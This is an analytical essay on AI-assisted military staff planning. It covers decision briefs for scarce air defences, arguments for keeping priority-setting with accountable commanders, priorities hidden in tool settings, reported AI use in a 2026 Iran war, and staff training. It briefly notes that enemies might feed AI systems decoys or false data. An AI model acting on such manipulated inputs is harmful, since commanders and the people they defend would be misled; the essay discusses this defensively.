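A draft can pass every check and still leave a choice open. Suppose the air-defence specialists in the battery example report that partial cover is worthless after all. The headquarters then has six batteries for a port, an air base and a city that together need eight, and two more batteries arrive in 30 days. The commander, or someone above the commander, should decide which site waits, and the planner should set out that choice on a single page.

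### A decision brief for six batteries

AI drafts are good raw material for this page if each starts from a different priority. The planner gives the tool the checked figures and asks for one draft that puts supplies and aircraft first and another that puts the alliance first. The tool also has to explain how each plan could fail on its own terms, because Denzel's method depends on showing the commander where each framing breaks. The staff copies both drafts into the same fields, and the responsible section replaces any figure that the tool made up. The result might look like this:

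| | Supplies and aircraft first | Alliance first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batteries at port / base / city | 3 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 2, with one in reserve |
| What goes short, and for how long | The city, for 30 days | The air base, for 30 days |
| Chance of at least one attack there | About 26% | About 14% |
| How the plan could fail | The ally leaves the war and closes the port | The base burns and nobody can escort the supply ships |
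| Who bears the risk | The city's residents and the allied government | Air and ground crews, and every unit that relies on their aircraft |
| Who may accept it | The higher commander, because losing the ally would imperil the whole campaign | The commander |
| What reopens the decision | Enemy launchers move towards the city, or the new batteries are late | Enemy drones start watching the base, or the new batteries are late |

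A third plan would leave the port open, but it scores lower than the plan that leaves the base open, whichever officer's values are used. A one-line note under the table is enough to explain to the commander why the third plan is missing.

A tired staff may drift towards the alliance-first plan simply because their own commander can approve it tonight, while the other plan needs approval from a higher headquarters. The planner should call that headquarters early, so that the staff doesn't choose a plan just because it is easier to get approved.

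The brief also needs a risk statement in the terms of the joint method. For the first plan, it might read:

> The city will have no air defence from day 1 to day 30, which creates a near-term risk to mission. An enemy missile attack on it in that period is Unlikely (about 26%, or about 45% if the daily chance is double our estimate). An attack could drive the ally out of the war and leave the command able to achieve only its most critical objectives, at substantial cost (a Major consequence). We rate the baseline risk as Significant, but our confidence is low because we don't know how the enemy will react to the gap. The risk depends on whether the enemy sees the gap, how fast it can move launchers, and whether the new batteries arrive on time. The risk owner is [higher commander to confirm].

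The "Significant" here is an assumption, and a real assessor would read the level off the official graph. The rating also depends on which event is being rated. The 26% is the chance of an attack, but the Major harm happens only if the ally then leaves the war. If one attack in three would make the ally leave, the chance of the harm is about 9%, which is probably Very Unlikely, and the baseline risk may drop a level. An LLM can easily attach the probability of one event to the consequence of another, so a reviewer should check that both ratings refer to the same event.

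If the staff recommends one of the plans, the recommendation should go on a separate line with the name of the officer who makes it. The commander's answer goes on the same page, with the time and the main reason.

### What reopens the decision

A useful trigger is one that a named person can observe early enough to act on. Suppose it takes 36 hours to move two batteries to the city, and enemy launchers need 24 hours to drive from their depot to firing positions. If the staff waits to see the launchers move, the batteries will arrive 12 hours late. The intelligence section has to watch for something earlier, such as fuel trucks gathering at the depot. If there is no earlier sign, the commander should know before choosing that there won't be time to correct the choice.

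More triggers aren't necessarily better. If five triggers each give a false alarm on 4% of days, the staff will get at least one false alarm on nearly one day in five, and officers will soon stop responding to the alarms.

A late delivery should also send the decision back, because the commander accepted 30 days of risk and not 45. The right figure for the new decision is easy to get wrong. Seen from the first day, the chance of an attack within 45 days is about 36%. But if day 30 arrives without one, the chance over the remaining 15 days is only about 14%, and the commander should weigh that against the cost of moving batteries now. (A quiet month may also be evidence that 1% a day was too high.)

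An AI agent could watch for the triggers, alert the duty officer, and update the table with the new figures. The commander would then start from a current page instead of trying to remember the reasoning from a month ago.

### Why a person should decide

People who say that a machine can't set priorities may mean that it ranks aims badly, that it has no authority to rank them, or that nobody can hold it accountable for the result. These claims need separate arguments. If a model outperformed generals in every test, the first claim would be false, but the model would still have no authority and nobody could hold it accountable. Congress could authorise software to allocate air defences without improving the software's judgement.

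The best-known argument that AI models lack the ability to set priorities may really be about authority. Denzel writes that priority is "asserted by an authority" rather than discovered by planners in data. If so, a model that fails to find the priority in the data lacks the authority to set it rather than the skill. His argument also makes the claim about ability harder to prove, because if nobody can show in advance that a campaign's priorities are right, it is difficult to show that a machine's are worse than a general's.

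A stronger argument is that commanders know things that no document contains. The commander may have spent an evening with the ally's defence minister, or may know that one brigade is close to exhaustion. Wilcox and Metcalf emphasize this, arguing that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops, built on an intuitive grasp of their morale and capabilities, that automated tools can't replicate. That seems right, but a commander who loves one division may also protect it at the expense of a neighbouring one. And some of this knowledge is unavailable to the model only because nobody has written it down.

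There is little direct evidence on how well AI tools set priorities. The AI tool at the Army War College didn't prompt the strategy students to consider Taiwan, but Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, models often changed their answers when asked the same escalation question again, so a planner who asks for a ranking twice may get two different rankings. Models also tend to rate their own output more highly, so a staff shouldn't ask a model to choose between its own framing and a staff member's.

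Models produce rankings whenever someone asks, and armed forces already use them. *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*, Verkkouutiset's Finnish account of a Washington Post report, describes Maven and Claude automatically ranking targets in Iran by importance. But such a ranking takes the aim of the campaign as given. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success, and he thinks leaders have confused the two.

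So the evidence supports only the modest claim that nobody has yet shown that models rank aims reliably. Even that could change with the next model, so a headquarters shouldn't base a permanent rule on it.

The claim about authority is true today because law and doctrine give these decisions to particular people. Even if a model's ranking matched the commander's exactly, it would not be an order. Whether the rules should stay that way is a harder question. The 101st Airborne captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, answer that command responsibility is the function for which an officer is commissioned. This describes the job accurately but doesn't explain why it shouldn't change. Commanders already delegate a great deal. A commander could reasonably order that if a battery at the port breaks down, software may send the reserve battery there without further approval. In that case the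 commander has already ranked the port first, and the software only applies the ranking. Letting the software decide whether the port still comes first would be a different kind of delegation, and the case against it needs reasons beyond the current rules.

The case for putting the choice to the commander rests mostly on accountability. A superior can question commanders, relieve them of command or put them on trial, but these measures have no meaning when applied to a model. Accountability also affects the decision itself, because a general who expects to explain to an inquiry why a city was left undefended has good reason to ask one more question before signing. The people in that city also have a claim to an explanation from whoever chose to leave them exposed.

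There are at least two good objections. First, human accountability often works badly, as it has so far over the Minab school strike. Fear of blame can also make decisions worse, because splitting resources evenly and failing everywhere is easier to defend than choosing to leave a gap. Second, accountability requires only a signature, so a commander could sign the machine's ranking in ten seconds and be fully answerable for it.

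The failures in the Minab case are a reason to keep naming risk owners and to name them more clearly. The objection about signatures is harder to answer, because a commander can sign for a plan and become liable for it without having reasons for choosing it. One test is whether the commander can give the best argument for the rejected plan. A commander who can't has probably approved what was presented rather than making a choice. If commanders must also pass this test, accountability seems the strongest of the three grounds, and it would still apply if models became good at ranking.

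### Let the tool question the commander

A middle position is to use the AI tool to generate questions for the commander to answer. The captains' brigade used a tool this way with its staff, and the captains call it a "staff coach, not a staff commander". The same approach could help a commander work out priorities that the written intent leaves vague.

The calculation can make the questions much easier. In the battery example, the chance of an attack is about 26% at the city and 14% at the base. If the base is worth 4, the expected losses are equal when the city is worth 0.14 × 4 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.1. The tool can therefore prompt the commander to judge whether losing the city would be at least roughly half as bad as losing the base, without having to put a number on the city. A commander who immediately says yes has chosen the alliance-first plan, provided the attack estimates are about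 right.

The tool can then test the answer with follow-up questions, such as whether the commander would still leave the base open if that lasted 60 days or if the base held twice as many aircraft. It might also reword the original question, switching between what would be saved and what would be lost, because people often answer the two versions differently. If the answers conflict, the tool should show the conflict and leave it to the commander. Averaging the answers would produce a priority that the commander never expressed.

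A danger of this method is that whoever picks the questions decides which trade-offs come up. If the questions cover only aircraft and cargo, the commander's concern for refugees will never come up. A staff officer should read the questions beforehand and add any that are missing, and the session should begin with an open question. The captains don't report measuring whether the tool's questions improved the brigade's plans, so the case for this approach rests mainly on how little effort it takes. It also uses some of the time that AI saves elsewhere, but Denzel would consider that time well spent, because he thinks faster drafting should lead commanders and staffs to slow down when they make choices.

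### How a choice passes to the tool unnoticed

Few commanders would openly hand their priorities to software. It is much more likely to happen through settings that look technical.

Default weights are one way a tool can end up applying priorities the commander didn't choose. A planner might give speed double weight during a January exercise, and the tool might keep that setting. The staff might then use the tool for a real operation in March without remembering the change.

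Filters can influence the choice even more, because the commander never sees the plans they remove. Suppose a tool hides every plan that leaves a site with more than a 25% chance of attack. In the battery example, it would hide the plan that leaves the city open (26%) and keep the one that leaves the base open (14%). The commander would see one plan and approve it. Whoever set the 25% limit, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose, would in effect have made the decision. If the intelligence section lowered its estimate of the city's daily risk from 1% to 0.9%, the monthly figure would fall to about 24% and the plan to leave the city open would reappear.

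When there isn't enough capacity to meet every request at once, ranking them means deciding which ones will wait. If 200 requests for airlift compete for 35 flights a day, the 36th request waits until the second day and the last waits until the sixth. If the tool sorts by time of submission, the units that submit their requests earliest get aircraft first.

Lack of time makes these problems worse. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had surely studied many of them in advance, and teams worked in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. But no single commander could have weighed each target against the alternatives that day. At that pace, a commander has to set the priorities before the list arrives, because afterwards there is only time to stop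 something that looks wrong.

A simple defence is to keep a one-page record of every weight, filter and sorting rule in the tool, including who chose each one and when. Before an important decision, a planner changes each setting slightly and reruns the comparison. If the top option changes or a previously hidden option appears, the planner takes that setting to the commander. Technicians can handle the other settings.

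### Transportation Command in the Iran war

The commander's choice starts to go out of date once the operation begins. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for all the other commands, had to replan constantly after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. By the end of June it had flown more than 1,500 air missions for the war, with surges of 30 to 40 a day directly into the region, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

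The command put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations centre for the first time. Operators brought them problems, and the team had 24 hours to build a basic working tool, which it then improved from feedback. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, described the results in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all of them inside Maven. One read incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect transport, such as those about a country's limits on the use of its bases or airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous 24 hours of movements for the commander, Gen. Randall Reed, which used to take a team of four or five people hours.

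The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that about half of these tools are still in use, and that others combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand. It also notes that all the figures come from one official and that nobody has checked them independently. Keeping half is a respectable rate for prototypes built in a day. But officers worked for a while with some 16 tools that the command later dropped, and the public accounts don't explain why.

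The clearest example of replanning came on 2 March, when Spain blocked US access for the campaign. More than a dozen tankers that refuel other aircraft in flight had to leave two bases in the south of the country. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the command used AI agents operationally for the first time to work out how much capacity other airfields had. This was a good use of AI because the question was urgent and mostly factual, and people could check the answer by calling the airfields.

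The agents didn't decide whether to respect Spain's refusal, or which missions would lose their tankers if the other airfields were full. The public accounts also don't describe any tool that chose whose cargo would wait. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed credits the technology with helping to "speed up the development of options and decisions". He also says Central Command was getting help from Indo-Pacific Command, mainly with fuel, so someone had to judge how much the Pacific could spare. Many details of the tools remain classified, so outsiders can't rule out that one influenced such judgements.

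A commander could most easily miss a choice in the 15-second summary. Samuelson's example includes the number of late movements. If 31 of 35 flights arrive on time, the summary looks reassuring, but one of the four late flights may carry interceptors for a base that has only enough for one more night. The commander should choose in advance a few deliveries that the summary must always list by name, and update that list whenever the main effort changes.

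In *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026), Reed warns of a more hostile version of this problem, in which enemies manipulate algorithms until logisticians make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". For example, an enemy who could make a threatened airfield look full might redirect tankers without using force.

### Interceptors from South Korea

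The same war forced a choice between regions, and early reports got part of it wrong. In March, Military Times' *Iran war may force US to shift missile defenses from South Korea* (2026) relayed a report that the Army was moving parts of a THAAD battery to the Middle East. THAAD shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude, and the United States has only eight of these systems, according to Abraham's *Thaad missile system move*. But The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026) reports that the launchers went only as far as an air base about 60 kilometres from Seoul, and that all six were back at their own base by June. The US commander in Korea, Gen. Xavier Brunson, told the Senate in April that THAAD had stayed in Korea and that he was sending munitions forward instead.

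The scale became clearer in August. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 패트리엇 재고 급감⋯한반도 방어 공백 우려*, summarises a New York Times report, citing US officials, that the United States had moved hundreds of advanced air-defence missiles and some naval forces to the Middle East from South Korea and elsewhere in Asia. It had fired more than 1,500 Patriot interceptors in the war and had fewer than 1,700 left. If few were produced during the war, it had used nearly half its stock. Replacing the missiles would take more than two years at the current production rate.

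Public information fills in only part of the decision brief for this case. The Middle East came first and Asia went short. US forces in Korea bear much of the risk, since an American official feared that the transfer left them more vulnerable in a clash with North Korea. South Koreans bear it too. Their president, Lee Jae Myung, opposed such moves but acknowledged to his cabinet that he couldn't prevent them. No public account names who decided. If the transfer followed the normal route, the Secretary did, but the Pentagon told Military Times that it doesn't comment on the movement of specific assets.

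The choice is easy to defend. Iran was firing hundreds of missiles and North Korea was not, and Lee said his country's own forces were enough to deter the North. The harder question is how long Asia would go short. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, warned two months before the war that missile-defence munitions were critically short and that the shortage would last into 2030. The Business Times' *US facing strategic inventory munitions shortfalls due to attacks on Iran* reports that Pentagon officials later acknowledged "strategic inventory shortfalls" to the inspector general. The same month, President Trump described US stocks of better munitions as virtually unlimited. A president may have good reasons to hide a shortage from an enemy, but officers can't easily revisit a decision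 about a shortage that their government denies.

Some parts of a decision can't be reversed. The THAAD launchers returned to their base in an afternoon, and unused interceptors can be flown home, but the ones fired over the Middle East are gone, whatever happens next in Korea. Staff should mark in the decision brief which parts of a choice the commander can still reverse after a week, and the commander should spend most of the available time on the parts that can't be reversed by then.

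## Organise and train the staff

Writing decision briefs, watching for triggers and recording a tool's settings all take staff time. AI drafting can free that time, but only if the headquarters changes who does what. Officers must also know enough about planning to judge a draft they didn't write.

### Students who asked each other instead

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in its 2024–25 academic year. In four of them, a few students had an LLM tool not tied to one developer's model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) combined surveys of the students with the vendor's records of how often they used the tool. Chapa taught at the college and Cantu was a graduate.

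Students used the tool most in mission analysis and much less in the later steps. Chapa and Cantu think this is because mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, which means producing many ideas before sorting them. The few who kept using it in those later steps said its answers were better. Practice may have helped them, or the students who got poor answers may have already stopped using it.

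Students also turned to the tool for subjects they didn't know. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties, and those who consulted the tool often learned nothing new. An artillery officer planning supply gains the most from the tool but is also the least likely to notice that its fuel figure is based on good roads. Someone who knows the subject should check that work, even if only by phone.

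Small groups often didn't use the tool, because students settled their questions by talking to each other. Chapa and Cantu want to build AI into the team's routine. Their planning templates would require AI output at fixed checkpoints, such as initial mission analysis, COA comparison and risk assessment. Team leaders would write prompts in advance, and a few well-trained members would coach the rest.

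Nobody measured whether the students who talked to each other wrote worse plans, so low use of the AI tools may not have been a problem. When the supply and artillery planners argue, the staff may discover that both are counting on the same trucks. Checkpoints still seem worth trying if the group writes its own answer first. Three 20-minute checkpoints would take a team of ten about ten person-hours, so a team with a simple order should probably skip some.

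### The case for a smaller staff

Other writers would cut the number of staff. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) says that headquarters have grown as war has spread to the air, space and information, with diminishing returns. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in July 2025, called for smaller staffs built around AI agents. Richards and Arrington made a more detailed case in War on the Rocks in October 2026.

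The part of a headquarters that produces information would shrink, while the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it would stay largely intact. The easiest cuts are in collecting data and assembling briefings. Intelligence synthesis, running estimates and course-of-action development would also need fewer people, although that work requires more interpretation. Experienced officers would stay to question the AI's output, and the commander would still decide what risk to accept.

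One argument for a smaller staff is that it is easier to coordinate. Each new specialty adds expertise, but its work has to fit with everyone else's. Twelve sections have 66 pairs that may need to reconcile their work, while eight sections have only 28. A smaller headquarters also needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is easier to move and harder for drones to find.

The main cost is depth. Suppose that a division's plans cell has nine people, that each has an 80% chance of being fit for work on a given day of a war, and that the cell needs at least three of them. With nine people, it falls short about one day in 3,000. With four, it falls short almost one day in five. (This assumes that people drop out independently, which is false if one missile hits the tent they share. If a smaller staff is much less likely to attract the missile, some of the cut pays for itself.)

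Losing the network is another danger, because four people who rely on AI to do the work of nine can't do it all by hand. Richards and Arrington acknowledge both dangers. They add that an enemy could feed the system decoys and false signals, and a headquarters with too few analysts might process this information quickly without recognising that it is false.

One proposal is for the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for a smaller staff. A useful pilot would put the small staff and a full one through the same exercise, then cut the network and remove a section chief halfway through. The evaluators should count the shortages each staff missed as well as the hours it took. They should not give the small staff hand-picked officers or daily help from the vendor, because an ordinary headquarters would have neither.

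Wilcox and Metcalf, at the Army War College, doubt that AI agents justify reorganising staffs yet. They argue that LLMs calculate unreliably, don't really reason about geography, and lose track of material that exceeds their working memory. An agent carries out a series of such tasks without stopping, so errors can compound. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and nobody checks between them, the whole series is right only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the whole series is right about 90% of the time.

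This objection depends on the model, and Wilcox and Metcalf concede that the technology has already improved. They also object that commanders may lose control of a process they can't follow. A more accurate agent doesn't remove this problem, and a staff that can't explain the plan won't be much help when the commander has to change it.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is adding AI agents but does not present them as replacements for people. It has mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Human teams check the agents' work daily, and the command decides task by task what an agent may do alone. This approach cuts fewer posts at first, but the command learns where it needs people before it cuts them.

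### Why Pentagon staff work is slow to automate

Action officers are the Pentagon staff who write papers, prepare briefings and get other offices to agree to them. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, writes that they do much the same work as their predecessors in 1956. Canter divides the work into five stages: somebody sets a requirement, an office gets the assignment, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and somebody makes sure people act on it.

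He describes a task that failed at all five. A departing deputy signed a memo ordering a new decision tool but named nobody to contact about it. The task went to several wrong offices and reached Canter weeks late. It was new enough to need original thought, but nobody gave it any. The proposed tool relied on technical systems that didn't exist, and no standing body oversaw the work.

Software with access to the organisation charts could have sent the memo to the right office on the first day, and Canter expects AI to be consistently better than people at this. But the software couldn't have supplied the missing owner or infrastructure. Canter thinks heavier automation would probably have made a bad idea look more legitimate.

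Faster drafting also saves little time when most of the delay is elsewhere. Suppose a paper takes two days to write and then spends four days in each of five offices, 22 days in all. If an LLM cuts the writing to an hour, the paper still takes just over 20 days. If every office now writes three times as many papers, each one may take longer than before.

Canter says much of the software already exists, but agencies lack shared ideas about where to use it. Agencies are also tempted to skip training because chatbots look easy to use. Classified networks are cut off from the internet and differ in design, so secret work will probably lag behind unclassified work. If only some offices automate, teams that depend on each other will coordinate less well.

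Old data systems are another obstacle. Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) describes an Army effort to use AI in budgeting. The Army first had to move databases and merge systems that relied on manual entry. Leaders want to know, for example, how changing the number of soldiers would affect what the Army can spend on munitions. Staff still work that out by hand, which can take weeks. An answer within a day would let leaders compare several versions of the trade-off before choosing one.

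For setting priorities automatically, Canter prefers software that follows rules people have written. A reader can trace the software's rankings back to a rule and the person who wrote it, which is much harder with an LLM. Whoever writes a rule is still setting priorities, so that person needs the authority to do so.

### Do planners lose the skill?

Junior staff often produce the information, and they learn to judge it partly by producing it. In an invented example, a captain in a supply section has reports of 60,000 litres of fuel, which would last the force four days at 15,000 litres a day. She phones the battalions and learns that 15,000 litres are in trucks that have broken down, so the usable fuel will last three days. She also learns which battalion reports carelessly and what it is like to tell a commander that the plan is a day short of fuel.

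An AI tool working from the database would write "four days". Someone might correct the figure later, but the captain would have missed out on the phone calls. After a few years of approving such estimates, she may be worse at noticing when a number is wrong and at judging which shortages a unit can work around. The second skill is much of what a planner needs when recommending who should wait.

Whether this happens is an open question. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia review research on civilians that links AI use to less mental effort and, in one study, to remembering less of what was learned. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports research at the Wharton business school in which people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong.

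These findings are a good reason to worry about the captain, but none of the research follows military planners over a career. People who check less today may still be able to check, and students who forget a lesson are different from officers who practise a job for years.

Much of the military writing on skill loss relies on analogy or general argument. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* compares unused military skills to the muscles that once moved our ancestors' ears. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, warns that staff skill may shift from thinking to supervising outputs. An essay in Ryan's newsletter *Futura Doctrina* suggests the loss may start earlier, because future officers who leaned on AI at university may arrive less able to challenge the technology. The essay also says more study is needed.

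A decline in planning skill wouldn't by itself show that AI caused it. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, points out in Navy Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026) that officers with two decades of war experience are retiring and taking their judgement with them.

AI might even speed up learning. A captain who writes one estimate a week could instead review ten, including some with planted errors, and find out each time what she missed. An army could test this fairly cheaply by having some new supply officers write estimates by hand for six months while others review AI drafts, then turning off the tools and giving everyone the same flawed reports. The Army Research Laboratory still lists as future work the question of which thinking skills planners will need, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen,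 accelerate battlefield planning*.

### Learning with iron sights first

The Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School teaches up to 250 captains and officers of similar rank in a 41-week course. In early summer 2025 it planned a single 90-minute lecture on AI, but by August its director wanted students planning with AI tools by February 2026. Aich, a major on the faculty who helped lead the work, describes what followed in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*.

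The school had no budget for this and no AI experts, so it offered an elective in which students built the tools themselves. They could use only unclassified data, and the tools had to run on a free account. Twenty-three students volunteered, and the 13 who finished each put in 10 to 80 extra hours. Ten of their tools were good enough for the school's planning exercises.

One tool cut the time needed to draw a command-and-control diagram from hours to 20 or 30 minutes. Teams that previously had time to show the commander only one arrangement could now compare several. Another tool ran supply calculations and flagged problems that planners might miss in a hurry.

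The students had already learned the planning process by hand. Aich observed that those who planned well got better results from AI because they quickly spotted invented facts and weak assumptions, while weaker planners were more likely to miss serious flaws in a polished product. She gives no scores, and students who volunteer for up to 80 hours of extra work aren't typical. Still, her account supports teaching the manual method first, and it suggests that a headquarters shouldn't assign its weakest planners to check AI drafts.

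The Army's Command and General Staff College also wants students to understand the planning process before they use AI to speed it up, according to Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). But the college introduces AI early in the year and moves towards custom tools as the exercises get harder. Neither school has published a comparison of graduates who started using AI at different stages of their training. Until one does, a headquarters could have junior officers write one estimate a week without AI and compare it with the tool's version.

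### Choose what to do with the saved hours

AI may free many staff hours for other work in some headquarters. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* estimates that existing AI could heavily affect about 45% of a logistician's daily work and 47% of an intelligence officer's. These figures are rough, since SCSP, a policy group, matched Army jobs to civilian ones, and they measure affected work rather than time saved. SCSP recommends spending the reclaimed hours on training and warfighting instead of more slides. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) describes an imagined staff officer who gets home in time for dinner. Using some of the time for rest is also reasonable, because tired planners make mistakes.

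Suppose AI cuts the division's planning for the river crossing from 24 hours to 18. The commander could use the six hours saved in at least four ways.

If nobody decides otherwise, the staff will probably write more products, and the brigades will have more to read. Extra work is worthwhile if it gives the commander another real option, as the diagrams did at the Expeditionary Warfare School, but a longer annex usually doesn't.

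The division could issue the order six hours earlier. If the brigades and battalions each still keep a third of the time they receive, the companies get 24 hours instead of about 21. The companies gain less than half of the time the division saved because the brigades and battalions use the rest.

The Army could cut posts, but this is the hardest choice to reverse because it takes ten years to replace a planner who has ten years' experience. The Army should wait until a staff of the smaller size has planned successfully with its AI tools switched off.

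The commander could also spend longer on the priorities. Spending two more hours deciding which brigade gets the bridge would leave the companies about 53 minutes less under the same rule. This is worthwhile if the discussion might change who gets the bridge, or if it gives the corps time to find a second one. The commander should set those two hours aside before planning starts and send the order out four hours early. If the division has enough bridges for both brigades, the commander should send the order as soon as the staff has checked it.
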